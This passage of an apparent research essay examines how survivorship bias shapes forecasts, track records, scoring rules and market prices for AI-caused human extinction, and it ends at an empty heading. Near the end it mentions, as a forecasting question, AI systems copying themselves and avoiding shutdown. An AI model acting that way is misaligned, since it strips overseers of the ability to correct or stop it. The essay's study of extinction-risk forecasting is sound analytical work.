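New evidence about AI, as reflected in the personal estimate, therefore accounts for only about two points of the rise. Most of the rise comes from changes in how much the author defers to other people and to the past. The halving in the last row is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest deduction for failed predictions would still make a noticeable difference.

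The author gives two reasons for making no such deduction. One is the anthropic shadow. The author argues that we shouldn't take comfort in not having gone extinct, because no one would be here to discuss it if we had. This argument fails the same test as the others. Suppose you think doomsday prophets are equally likely to have no insight or to have a 5% chance of being right each time. If 20 independent predictions of extinction then fail, your credence in the prophets' insight should fall from 50% to 26%. People on Earth can do this calculation just as Jill could on Mars. Besides, many failed prophecies were of wars, plagues or the return of a god, which would have left plenty of witnesses.

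The other reason is that the failed predictions came mostly from cranks and religious zealots with little connection to science, while those who warn about AI include leading researchers in the field. This is a much better reason, and it doesn't depend on who could have observed what. When a preacher calculates a date from scripture and is wrong, that is strong evidence against his method, but it counts against a computer scientist's forecast only to the extent that the two reason in similar ways. The author thinks that nuclear weapons are the only other case in which leading experts have warned that their own field might cause extinction, and a single case can't justify a large deduction. So the author may have been right to drop most of the deduction, but not because of the anthropic shadow.

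### A biased record and a correct belief

Forecasts of extinction come only from histories with survivors, so they are a biased sample of all the forecasts that people might have made. It is tempting to infer that each survivor's belief must be biased too. Jack's planet shows why that doesn't follow. Take 100,000 histories with each of the two eruption rates he considered, and let 11 generations pass:

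| Chance of an eruption per generation | Histories at the start | Histories with survivors | Survivors who find exactly one past eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100,000 | 139 | 54 |
| 1/11 | 100,000 | 39,100 | 3,855 |

In the first row, the 139 groups of survivors will find one past eruption on average, although a rate of 1/2 would normally produce five or six in 11 generations. Their records understate the danger by the factor of 5.5 that Ćirković and colleagues calculated. But someone who has found one eruption doesn't know which row they are in. Of the 3,909 groups with that record, 3,855 live with the lower rate, so every group with that record should be 98.6% confident that its rate is the lower one. The other 54 will be wrong even though their reasoning is sound. Multiplying every group's estimate by 5.5 would correct those 54 but mislead the other 3,855.

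## What survivors see when they look back over the whole record

A forecaster who is alive at the next recording knows that humanity has survived so far, while someone looking back from 2100 will know that it survived until 2100. The view from 2100 therefore also excludes histories in which extinction came after the recording but before 2100. Forecasters in those histories had, on average, seen more alarming evidence and given higher estimates. Without them, the recorded estimates fall over time, even across years in which extinction could not have happened.

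### A safety report that kills nobody

Take a forecaster who puts extinction by 2100 at 30% and thinks that today's AI systems are too weak to kill everyone. Next year a laboratory will publish a report on whether its safety methods are likely to work on much stronger systems. The forecaster will move to 50% if the report is alarming and to 10% if it is reassuring, and thinks the two equally likely. Since nobody can die before the report comes out, the elapsed hazard H is zero and the survival formula predicts no fall. In 1,000 such histories:

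| Report | Credence afterwards | Histories | Extinct by 2100 | Safe in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Reassuring | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Both | 30% on average | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

When the report comes out, all 1,000 histories contain a living forecaster, and their estimates average 30%. By 2100 only 700 histories have anyone left to read those estimates. In these, the average after the report was

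(250 × 50% + 450 × 10%) / 700 = 24.3%

If a historian in 2100 could collect the records of all 700 surviving histories, they would find that the average estimate fell by 5.7 points when the report appeared. But no danger had passed by then, and every forecaster had reasoned correctly. The average rose to 43.3% in the 300 histories that ended in extinction, which balances the fall among the survivors.

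### The variance formula

The same calculation works for any kind of news. Let q be the forecaster's credence in extinction at some time t before the horizon. A history in which the forecaster is at q has a 1 − q chance of ending safely, compared with 1 − p0 for histories in general. Keeping only the safe endings therefore multiplies the share of histories at q by (1 − q)/(1 − p0). In the example, this cuts the share with an alarming report from 50% to 36%. With the new weights,

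average q, given a safe ending = average of q(1 − q) / (1 − p0)

The average of q across all histories is p0, and the average of q² is p0² plus the variance of q. Substituting these gives

average q, given a safe ending = p0 − (variance of q) / (1 − p0)

Both possible credences in the example are 20 points from 30%, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Dividing by 0.7 gives the 5.7 points.

The variance measures how much the forecaster's opinion could have moved by time t. If they could learn nothing relevant by then, the variance is zero and the record stays level. The more they could learn, the better their estimates separate the histories that end well from those that don't, and the lower the average estimate in those that do. At the horizon everyone knows the outcome, so the variance is p0(1 − p0) and the formula gives an average of zero.

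Hart and Rinott (2020) use the same weighting in *Posterior Probabilities*, where Alice is about to receive some evidence about a claim that Carroll already knows is true. Alice expects her credence in the claim to stay level on average, while Carroll expects Alice's credence to rise. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew this fact. None did, although none was surprised by it. The statistician I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965, which he credited to Alan Turing. For the people of 2100, the true claim is that humanity was safe, so credence in safety should have risen on average and credence in extinction should have fallen.

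Forecasts can still rise in individual safe histories. More than a third of the safe histories in the example contain a rise from 30% to 50%. Large false alarms are rarer. A consistent forecaster at 30% has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 90%, or 333 histories in 1,000. Only a tenth of those end safely, so at most 33 of the 700 safe histories, or 4.8%, include a forecast of 90%. If someone in 2100 finds such a forecast in the archives, it will be unusual, but it won't prove that the forecaster was foolish.

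### Adding the danger that passed

The survival formula is a special case of the variance formula. If the only news is whether humanity is still alive, the credence at the next recording is 100% with probability H and (p0 − H)/(1 − H) otherwise. The variance formula then gives a fall of H(1 − p0)/(1 − H), as the survival formula does.

Usually survivors get other news too, and then the two conditions give different averages. In the earlier example, with p0 at 20% and H at 5%, survivors of the first period moved to 45% in 200 histories and to 8% in 750. Of the 200 histories at 45%, 110 end safely, as do 690 of the 750 at 8%.

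| Histories included | Number | Average credence at the second recording |
|---|---|---|
| All, with extinction counted as 100% | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Humanity alive at the second recording | 950 | 15.8% |
| Humanity safe in 2100 | 800 | 13.1% |

Living through the first period accounts for 4.2 points of the fall. The other 2.7 points appear only to someone who knows the final outcome.

### The same drift in continuous time

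If news arrives in many small pieces, the credence p moves a little at a time. Let σ² be the variance of its movements per year. Applying the variance formula to each small step, with the current p in place of p0, gives the average yearly drift in histories that end safely:

−σ² / (1 − p)

Across all histories, the drift is zero. The extra term comes from Doob's h-transform, a general method for finding how a random process behaves when you keep only the paths with a certain ending. The method gives each path more weight the more likely that ending is from its current position. Here the weight is the credence in safety, 1 − p.

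*Conditioned Martingales* (Perkowski and Ruf, 2012) proves that this reweighting is exactly right for a continuous martingale that starts above zero and must finish either at zero or at one fixed higher value. Credence in safety, 1 − p, is such a martingale because it finishes at 0 or 1. Keeping only the paths that avoid zero adds an upward drift equal to the variance rate, σ², divided by the current value, so credence in safety drifts up at a rate of σ²/(1 − p) and p drifts down at the same rate.

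The drift is strongest when doom looks nearly certain. Monthus and Mazzolo (2022), in *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition*, obtain the same term for a randomly moving particle that must never touch an absorbing wall. The particle drifts away at a rate of one divided by its distance from the wall, which for a credence in extinction is at 100%.

Kwa's model of one-point steps shows how large the effect is. If you keep only the safe endings, rises and falls are no longer equally likely, and the next step is a fall with these probabilities:

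| Current credence in extinction | Chance that the next step is a fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 100% |

At 99%, the next step has to be a fall, because a rise would take the forecaster to 100% and the history could not end safely. At 50%, the bias is too small to detect in one year of one forecaster's record. Kwa's forecaster makes about 250 changes a year, which gives an average fall of about five points over the first year, but the random movements have a standard deviation of about 16 points. A long record with several frightening peaks would be more misleading. People in 2100 would see a recovery after every peak and might conclude that humanity was good at last-minute rescues. Some of the rescues might be real, but survivors would see the same pattern even if none were.

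### Who may use the correction

People at the horizon can use the variance formula to interpret the old record because they know that humanity is safe, but a forecaster in 2026 doesn't know that. If the forecaster reads an alarming report and moves to 50%, half of the histories in which a forecaster is in that position end in extinction, so 50% is the right credence. Lowering it because survivors will one day see a lower average would assume that humanity survives, which is the question the forecast is meant to answer. If the forecaster were entitled to assume survival, the right credence would be zero.

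The forecaster should put extinction at 30% before the report, at 50% or 10% after it, and at zero in 2100, so nobody should ever hold 24.3% as their credence in extinction. The survivors' 15.8% is different, because a living forecaster can check that they are alive.

After a reassuring report, 90% of histories end safely, up from 70% before it. The new estimate of 10% already accounts for falls being typical of histories that end well, so that fact is no reason to take extra comfort from a fall.

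A reader can correct an old record only for the dangers that people have already lived through. Suppose half of the extinctions in the safety-report example would come before 2060, whichever report appeared. In 2060, 375 histories with an alarming report and 475 with a reassuring one would still have survivors, and the average estimate after the report across those histories would be 27.6%. In 2100 it would be 24.3%. No individual estimate changes, but the average looks lower to later readers because more of the doomed histories have dropped out. Someone in 2026 who looks back at estimates from 2023 is missing only the histories that ended in those three years, so if almost none did, the record needs almost no correction.

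### When survivors know how they survived

People in 2100 will probably know more than the bare fact that they are safe. They may know whether AI turned out to be harmless or whether humanity only just managed to control it. Hart and Rinott warn that extra knowledge of this kind can reverse the result, and give an abstract example with three possible states. Their numbers can be applied to AI by treating the three states as equally likely endings, with 800 histories each:

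| Ending | Reassuring early evidence | Alarming early evidence | Average credence in extinction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 300 | 500 | 37.1% |
| Safe, because AI was never very dangerous | 600 | 200 | 28.7% |
| Safe, after a narrow escape | 400 | 400 | 34.3% |

Forecasters begin at 33.3% and move to 23.1% after reassuring evidence or 45.5% after alarming evidence. Across both kinds of safe ending, the average forecast after the evidence is 31.5%, so the record falls, as the variance formula requires. Among narrow escapes alone, the average rises by a percentage point. Survivors who know that they narrowly escaped should therefore not expect to find a falling record, and a rising one would not be a sign that the early forecasters had panicked.

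### Survivorship in finance

Economists met the same problem in the history of stock markets. A market that collapses often leaves no long series of prices, so researchers mostly study markets that lasted. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) showed in *Survival* that a surviving market's average return is higher near the beginning of its record than near the end. Among surviving investments, those with more volatile returns also appear to have earned more, even if risk was never rewarded. The drift in extinction estimates also comes from looking only at survivors, and it too grows with the variance.

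To test whether survival could explain why American shares had beaten safer investments by so much, Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion collected returns from 39 markets. Goetzmann (2000) summarises the results in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. But weighted by the size of their economies, the other markets together grew by 3.39% a year, and he accepts that a gap of less than one percentage point is too small to explain the American lead over safer investments. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, reached a similar conclusion from theory, because a large survival bias would require a higher chance of market failure, judged in advance, than seems realistic. Similarly, survival could explain a big fall in extinction estimates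 only if H were higher than seems realistic.

Survivors' records can be biased on average without each one needing correction. *Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh 2011) simulates investments whose true average returns are unknown and could lie anywhere between −20% and 20% a year. An investment survives if its total return over ten years is better than −10%. Among survivors whose true return is 5%, the recorded return averages 6.3%, because the unlucky ones have dropped out. But an investor has to estimate the true return from the record. Among survivors with a *recorded* return of 5%, the true return averages 5%. The investor should not subtract anything, because the record already shows that the investment survived.

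Forecasts work the same way. In the safe histories, the average estimate after the safety report is 5.7 points lower than the average across all 1,000 histories. Yet the forecaster who estimated 10% was right to do so, and adding 5.7 points would have made that estimate worse.

Stambaugh also shows when a correction is needed. If an investor knows that two investments have the same true return and that the one on offer did better, that investment was probably lucky, and the right estimate of its return in his simulation is 2.7 points below its record. The failed investment matters because it has the same unknown true return as the survivor. For AI, the equivalent would be another civilisation that faced the same danger and died of it, but we know of none.

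The closest parallel is a contract that pays $1 if some event happens. *The Dynamics Of Equity Prices In Fallible Markets* (Bossaerts, 1998) gives an example in which such a contract starts at 25 cents and news then moves it to 33 or 20 cents. The average price across all contracts stays at 25 cents, but among those that eventually pay, it rises to 26.7. Bossaerts found the same tendency in real contracts on Microsoft's share price, traded on an exchange run by the University of Iowa. Over sixteen months, the contracts that ended up paying gained an average of 9.7% a day.

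Bossaerts noticed that one divided by the price does not drift, even among the winners. In his example it starts at 4 and averages 4 after the news. When he measured the Iowa returns in a way that uses this fact, they averaged −3.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method works even if the starting price was wrong, as long as traders respond correctly to news.

For extinction, the contract that pays is the one on safety, so we track 1/(1 − p). In the safety-report example it starts at 1/0.7, or 1.43. It then becomes 2 in 250 of the safe histories and 1.11 in the other 450, so the average is still 1.43. Bossaerts cautions that the method fails if news can settle the question completely, as an extinction does. The average of 1/(1 − p) among safe histories then falls to 1 − H times its starting value. With p0 at 20% and H at 5%, it falls from 1.25 to 1.19. A historian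 with hundreds of safe histories could use this drop to measure how much danger the forecasters thought they had lived through, but a historian with only one has just a single path to work from.

### Asking the people of 2100

Manifold Markets' *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe...* is a play-money bet on what survivors will say. The question's creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100. They will say what probability it was correct to give, in 2023, to smarter-than-human AI leaving humanity extinct or worse off than extinct before 2075. A trader who asked what happens if the creator is dead by then was told that whoever is in charge should run the poll as the creator would have. Traders have put the answer at 38%.

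The respondents will all live in a world where things turned out safely, so their risk estimates will probably skew low. One trader predicted that hindsight bias, the tendency to see what happened as having been likely all along, would be "enormous". Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without much hindsight bias.

Even experts with no hindsight bias could give a low answer, because the question has two meanings. They might take it to mean what risk the evidence available in 2023 supported. The outcome is then irrelevant, and if 30% was correct in 2023, it is still correct in 2100. Or they might take it to mean how dangerous AI really was. Suppose 2023's 30% came from thinking that the true risk was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Out of 1,000 histories, humanity would survive in 250 of the 500 with the higher risk and 450 of the 500 with the lower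 one. Survival is therefore evidence for the lower risk, and experts who had learned nothing else should now estimate the true risk at 24.3%. It would be unfair to fault the forecasters of 2023 for not giving that figure, because it depends on knowing that humanity survived.

Traders who expect the second reading should bid below their own estimate of the risk. If they think expert opinion of the true risk could move by about 20 points either way, as in this example, a price of 38% corresponds to an estimate of about 45% for 2023, or higher if they also expect hindsight bias. The first trader also pointed out that if smarter-than-human AI nearly always kills everyone, most people who live to answer the poll will be in histories where nobody built it. They would have no superintelligences to ask and little experience of the technology whose danger they had to judge.

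## What scores, track records and market prices can show about extinction forecasts

People usually decide which forecasters to trust by comparing their forecasts with what happened. For extinction, only survivors can make this comparison, so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of extinction will always have the best record.

### A good forecast with a bad score

Tournaments often grade forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the chance of extinction by some date really is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 1%:

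| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 30% | Score for saying 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 30% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| No extinction | 70% | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Average over both | | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If someone could collect scores from every possible history, the 30% forecaster would have the better score overall. But people can read scores only in histories without extinction, and in all of those the 1% forecaster's score is 900 times lower, where lower is better.

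The Brier score is normally a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which stating your true credence gives the best expected score. If your credence is q and you state x, you expect a score of

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x²

which is lowest when x equals q. If you leave out the extinctions, only the second term remains, and it is lowest when x is zero. A forecaster who cared only about scores that people will read should therefore say 0%, whatever they believed.

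Statisticians are more familiar with the opposite mistake, which is to judge forecasters only after a disaster and so favour people who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to do this. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible predictions and an "extremist" adds a large constant to each of them. The extremist's average squared error is about ten times as large over all outcomes, but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes, at 1.61 against 2.12. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over their failure to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted them. Nobody will hold such a trial after an extinction, so forecasters have the reverse incentive, to play the danger down.

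A harsher penalty for overconfidence doesn't solve the problem, because nobody would be left to impose it after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts a 0% chance of something that then happens. That is a good reason to use the score for rare disasters that leave survivors.

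### How little one survival proves

The factor of 900 makes the 1% forecaster look far more credible than they are. Humanity had a 99% chance of surviving if they were right and a 70% chance if the 30% forecaster was right. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.70, or 1.41, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now be 59% confident in the 1% forecaster. The logarithmic score is more informative here because the difference between the two penalties is the natural logarithm of that ratio. If humanity survives, the penalties are 0.36 for the 30% forecaster and 0.01 for the 1% forecaster, a difference of 0.35.

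A longer record would show which forecaster was more accurate if the forecasts were about events that people survive. If the true chance was 30% on each of 100 independent questions, about 30 of the events would happen, and the forecaster who said 1% each time would have a visibly worse average score. A longer record of extinction forecasts can't show this because it can only add more survivals.

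Some people wonder whether this already distorts public forecasts. Metaculus, a site where forecasters earn points instead of money, has hosted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* since 2017. By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters had produced a combined estimate of 1%. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that the best strategy for such a question is to enter the lowest possible probability, and worries that other forecasters take the advice seriously.

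Another reader doubted that it would tempt many people, because almost nobody forecasting today will be alive in 2100 to benefit from the points. A third roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists then, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and a 15% chance that they still care, which together come to about one in 10,000. The incentive to cheat is therefore tiny for 2100, though it could matter for a deadline of 2030. But forecasters have just as little to gain from thinking hard about the 2100 question, so the reliability of the 1% forecast depends on how much they want to be accurate.

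### Pruss's proof

Scoring can leave out the dead without encouraging the living to say zero if it grades the credences people will hold once they have learned more, instead of their current ones. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) considered this approach in *Forward-looking scoring rules* and suspected that it might stop being proper if people could die before learning more. In *Epistemic utilities and death*, posted the same day in April, he proved that it stays proper.

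Let L be the event that the forecaster is alive at the next recording, and let p_L be their credences after taking L into account. They receive the usual penalty for p_L if they are alive and zero penalty if they are dead. Could they lower their expected penalty by adopting other credences q today, which would become q_L if they lived?

1. The original score is proper, so a person with credences p_L expects no other credences to earn a lower penalty. Among the histories in which the forecaster lives, the expected penalty for p_L is therefore no higher than the expected penalty for q_L.
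2. Multiply both expected penalties by the forecaster's chance of living. The penalty for p_L is still no higher.
3. Since death counts as zero, these products are the expected penalties over all histories, including those in which the forecaster dies. Switching to q can't improve on p.

A forecaster who starts at 20%, with an elapsed hazard (H) of 5%, moves to 15.8% if they survive. That forecast earns an average Brier score of 0.133 over the 950 histories with survivors. Saying zero would now score worse, averaging 0.158, because 150 of those histories still end in extinction by 2100 and each would add a full point to the total.

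To calculate that average, though, someone has to know about the 150 later extinctions. This isn't a problem for Pruss, who is interested in the value of accurate beliefs, because a belief can be accurate even if nobody ever finds out. But a tournament organiser needs actual scores. If the organiser waits until 2100 and grades everyone on credences that take survival into account, every forecaster will say 0% and receive a perfect score. The scoring rule is still proper, but it no longer distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones.

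Even an outside observer who could see every ending would learn nothing from these scores about one part of the forecast. Pruss notes that a rule of this kind is not strictly proper. No other credences do better than your own, but some do equally well. In particular, two people get the same score if they disagree only about how likely each possible piece of news was. Here the news is whether the forecaster is alive, so three people with very different fears can end up with identical scores:

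| Chance of extinction before the next recording (H) | Chance of extinction by 2100 (p0) | Credence if alive at the next recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 15.8% |

A forecaster who saw no risk of extinction in the coming period and one who saw a 50% risk will both forecast 15.8% afterwards if they survive. Their survival favors the calmer forecaster by two to one, but the scores of their later forecasts don't reflect this. Pruss's lifetime total also includes the score of today's credences, which would separate forecasters who now say 15.8%, 20% and 57.9%. But to calculate that total, someone would also have to score today's credences in the cases where extinction comes early.

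### Contracts on extinction

Traders in prediction markets lose money when they are wrong, rather than points. But the owner of a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out won't be alive to collect. Traders therefore have a reason to bet No, as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out.

The size of the distortion depends on how much a dollar is worth in a history that ends in extinction, compared with one in which people survive. Call this value v. It might be a little above zero if the end came slowly enough for people to spend their winnings. Someone who buys the contract at price x loses x if humanity survives and gains 1 − x if it doesn't. With a credence of p in extinction, they break even when (1 − p)x = pv(1 − x), which gives

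x = pv / (1 − p + pv)

This is the formula that Ćirković and colleagues used for the share of surviving histories with a supervolcanic eruption in their past, with v in place of the chance of surviving one. It gives these prices for the forecaster who starts at 20% and falls to 15.8%:

| Value of $1 after extinction | Price at a credence of 20% | Price at a credence of 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20¢ | 15.8¢ |
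| 50¢ | 11.1¢ | 8.6¢ |
| 10¢ | 2.4¢ | 1.8¢ |
| Nothing | 0¢ | 0¢ |

A contract that pays out on human extinction trades at too low a price, because the payout would be worth little or nothing by then. Survivors should therefore also see a smaller fall in the price. If money is worthless after extinction, the price stays at zero and never falls. The hope of reselling at a profit when people become more frightened doesn't solve this, because the next buyer would have the same trouble collecting.

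If v never changed, readers could still learn from changes in the price. In every row but the last, the odds implied by the price and the odds implied by the forecaster's credence both fall by a quarter. But nobody knows v, and it could easily change. If traders came to expect a sudden end instead of a slow one, the price would drop even though they thought extinction just as likely as before.

Betting No isn't very attractive either. Suppose that in December 2026 a contract on extinction before January 2040 costs 10 cents. Someone certain that humanity will survive can pay 90 cents to receive $1 in 13 years, a return of about 0.8% a year. They could do better with a savings account, so they have little reason to push the price down to zero. The price can therefore stay at 10 cents even if nobody with money at stake believes the chance of extinction is 10%.

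On Manifold, where people trade with a play currency called mana, such prices are probably best read as polls. Ihor Kendiukhov has set up several markets there about AI doom and advertised them on LessWrong. A commenter replied that many of them are "mana-weighted polls", because traders can't benefit if the answer turns out to be Yes. Kendiukhov also warned that many of the markets are illiquid. A fairly small bet can therefore move the price a long way, and a change may reflect only one person's opinion.

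Some of Kendiukhov's questions avoid the problem because they are about events people would survive. One is whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. If he does, traders who bet Yes can collect, though they would have at most a year to use the money if he is right. But the price is only a forecast of what Yudkowsky will say.

### Prices for events that people survive

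The prospect of extinction can also distort the prices of contracts on other events. A model posted on LessWrong uses a six-sided die. A contract pays $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost 50 cents. But if the die lands on 1, all the traders die, and they don't care what happens to their money then. They consider only the other five numbers, three of which win, so they are willing to pay 60 cents.

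In general, let E be the event that pays and let X be an extinction before the contract settles. The traders' price is

P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

For the die, the price is 0.5 ÷ (5/6), or 60 cents, which matches the 60% probability of E given that people survive to see it. Prices are therefore too high as estimates of the probability of events that are more likely if people survive, and too low for events that are more likely if they go extinct.

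Nobody could discover this distortion from the market's track record. Across 600 histories with one roll each, the die kills everyone in 100, the contract pays in 300 and it expires worthless in 200. The survivors would find that contracts priced at 60 cents had paid 60% of the time, and would rightly call the market well calibrated. But a government that used the price before the roll to estimate the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 would get 60%, when the true chance was 50%.

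The effect on real markets is probably tiny for now. In the model's example, the risk of extinction before a contract settles is 3%, but it would fall to 0.2% if China invaded Taiwan and disrupted the supply of advanced chips. That difference would raise the price of an invasion contract from 9 cents to about 9.3. A contract that settles before the danger arrives isn't affected, because the traders will still be alive to pay their debts.

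Traders who bet on an existential disaster can't collect their winnings if it happens. Economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges instead, because their owners would want to use them in a disaster and their price would rise with the fear of one. But Armstrong, in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, thinks these markets have a bigger weakness, which the tickets would not fix. People who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes.

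Armstrong's remedy is a market in near misses, such as a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events are survivable and they recur, so traders would lose money whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk. Such a market could give a good estimate of how often near misses happen, but not of how likely the next one is to be fatal. In the earlier calculation with 20 high-risk years, survivors had to infer that likelihood from their own survival. For AI, traders would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

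### Payment before the end

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after an extinction, so some bets pay the pessimist first, such as the one that Caplan (2017) made with Yudkowsky. *Doom loans* observes that a bet like this is also a loan. A pessimist who receives $100 today and repays $200 in ten years is borrowing at 7.18% a year.

The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet doubles the money over about 13 years, so it is a loan at roughly 5.5% a year above inflation. How worried someone must be to accept it depends on what they would otherwise pay to borrow:

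| Borrower's usual interest rate, above inflation | Lowest credence in doom at which the bet is worth taking |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% or more | 0% |

Someone with credit card debt might gladly take the pessimist's side of the loan without fearing AI at all. The lender also has to trust that a person who expects the world to end will save enough to repay. You therefore can't infer much about either side's beliefs from the terms unless you know their finances.

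Economy-wide interest rates may reveal more, because they reflect savers' choices between spending now and later, and no one has to pay out after an extinction. People who fear that they won't live to spend their savings have less reason to save, so a growing fear of extinction should push long-term rates up. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

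A growing fear of extinction should raise yields, but they fell. The fall might mean that investors became less afraid, but yields also fall when people expect their incomes to grow more slowly or become less certain about the future. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper lists growth, uncertainty and existential risk as three ways that AI could move interest rates. The fall in yields is evidence that investors take AI seriously, but it can't be converted into a p(doom).

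Forecasters can also be paid for agreeing with other well-informed people. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may close at random after any forecast. Most participants are then paid according to how close their forecasts were to that of the last forecaster, who has seen all the earlier ones. Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of proven forecasters each try to predict the other's median answer.

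Both methods can pay people within days, so forecasters have no reason to say zero just because they couldn't collect after an extinction. The methods can draw out knowledge scattered among many people, but they can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the true risk is 30% and everyone else says 1%, a forecaster who says 30% loses under these methods too. Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scoring measures only "intersubjective truth", and want to rely on it only where it proves useful for predicting outcomes that people can check.

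### Short-run accuracy as a substitute

The most natural substitute is to compare forecasters on questions with early answers. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

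Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but they differed widely on some AI questions. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that AI systems would score as well as they did on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, while experts gave 21.4%. Experts also gave an 8.6% chance to AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave 2.3%. Each result was more than twice as likely under the experts' forecasts, so each distinguishes the two groups better than survival distinguishes an extinction forecast of 30% from one of 1%. But these questions test forecasts of how fast AI progresses, and someone can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill everyone. Experts also did worse than superforecasters on some climate questions. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual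 cost was $7.50.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. On a question about extinction, the same rule would give 0% and would have a perfect score for as long as anyone was alive to check it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-run estimates to trust, but participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. None of the 38 questions tested those views directly, so the result doesn't show that the more worried and less worried participants are equally right about extinction. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a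 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Most people in a second test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, were already worried. Three-quarters of the 421 forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The median forecasts for AI benchmarks were good. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was a score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for the revenue of three leading AI companies was much too low, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters who expected AI able to do every job by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The survey shows that worried people can forecast AI progress well, but it included too few unworried people to show much about whether the worry is justified.

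Better questions might help, but forecasters don't expect them to help much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent eight weeks with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

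The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. For a wider set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, the concerned gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The concerned put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. So much of their disagreement is about when the danger comes. Pruss's scores do not test that kind of disagreement when it concerns the chance of dying before the next recording.

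In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) estimated how much forecasters would learn about extinction from AI by 2100 from the answers to various questions, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told whether it happens. The figures are rough because they rest on the judgments of eight skilled forecasters, many made quickly. None of the popular questions from forecasting sites reached 0.3%. The best of the new questions, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. Forecasters would learn the most from disasters close to the one they feared, and waiting for enough of those to build a track record is hardly practical.

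## How much of a reported decline survival can explain

The published surveys show no general fall in AI risk estimates for survival to explain. Researchers have rarely asked the same people the same question about risk twice. When they have repeated a question about AI, the answers have mostly stayed level or moved towards expecting more from the technology. One small group did lower its median estimate, from 25% to 20%. Most of those who changed their estimates said why, so we can test whether survival could have been the cause.

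### Whether the estimates have fallen

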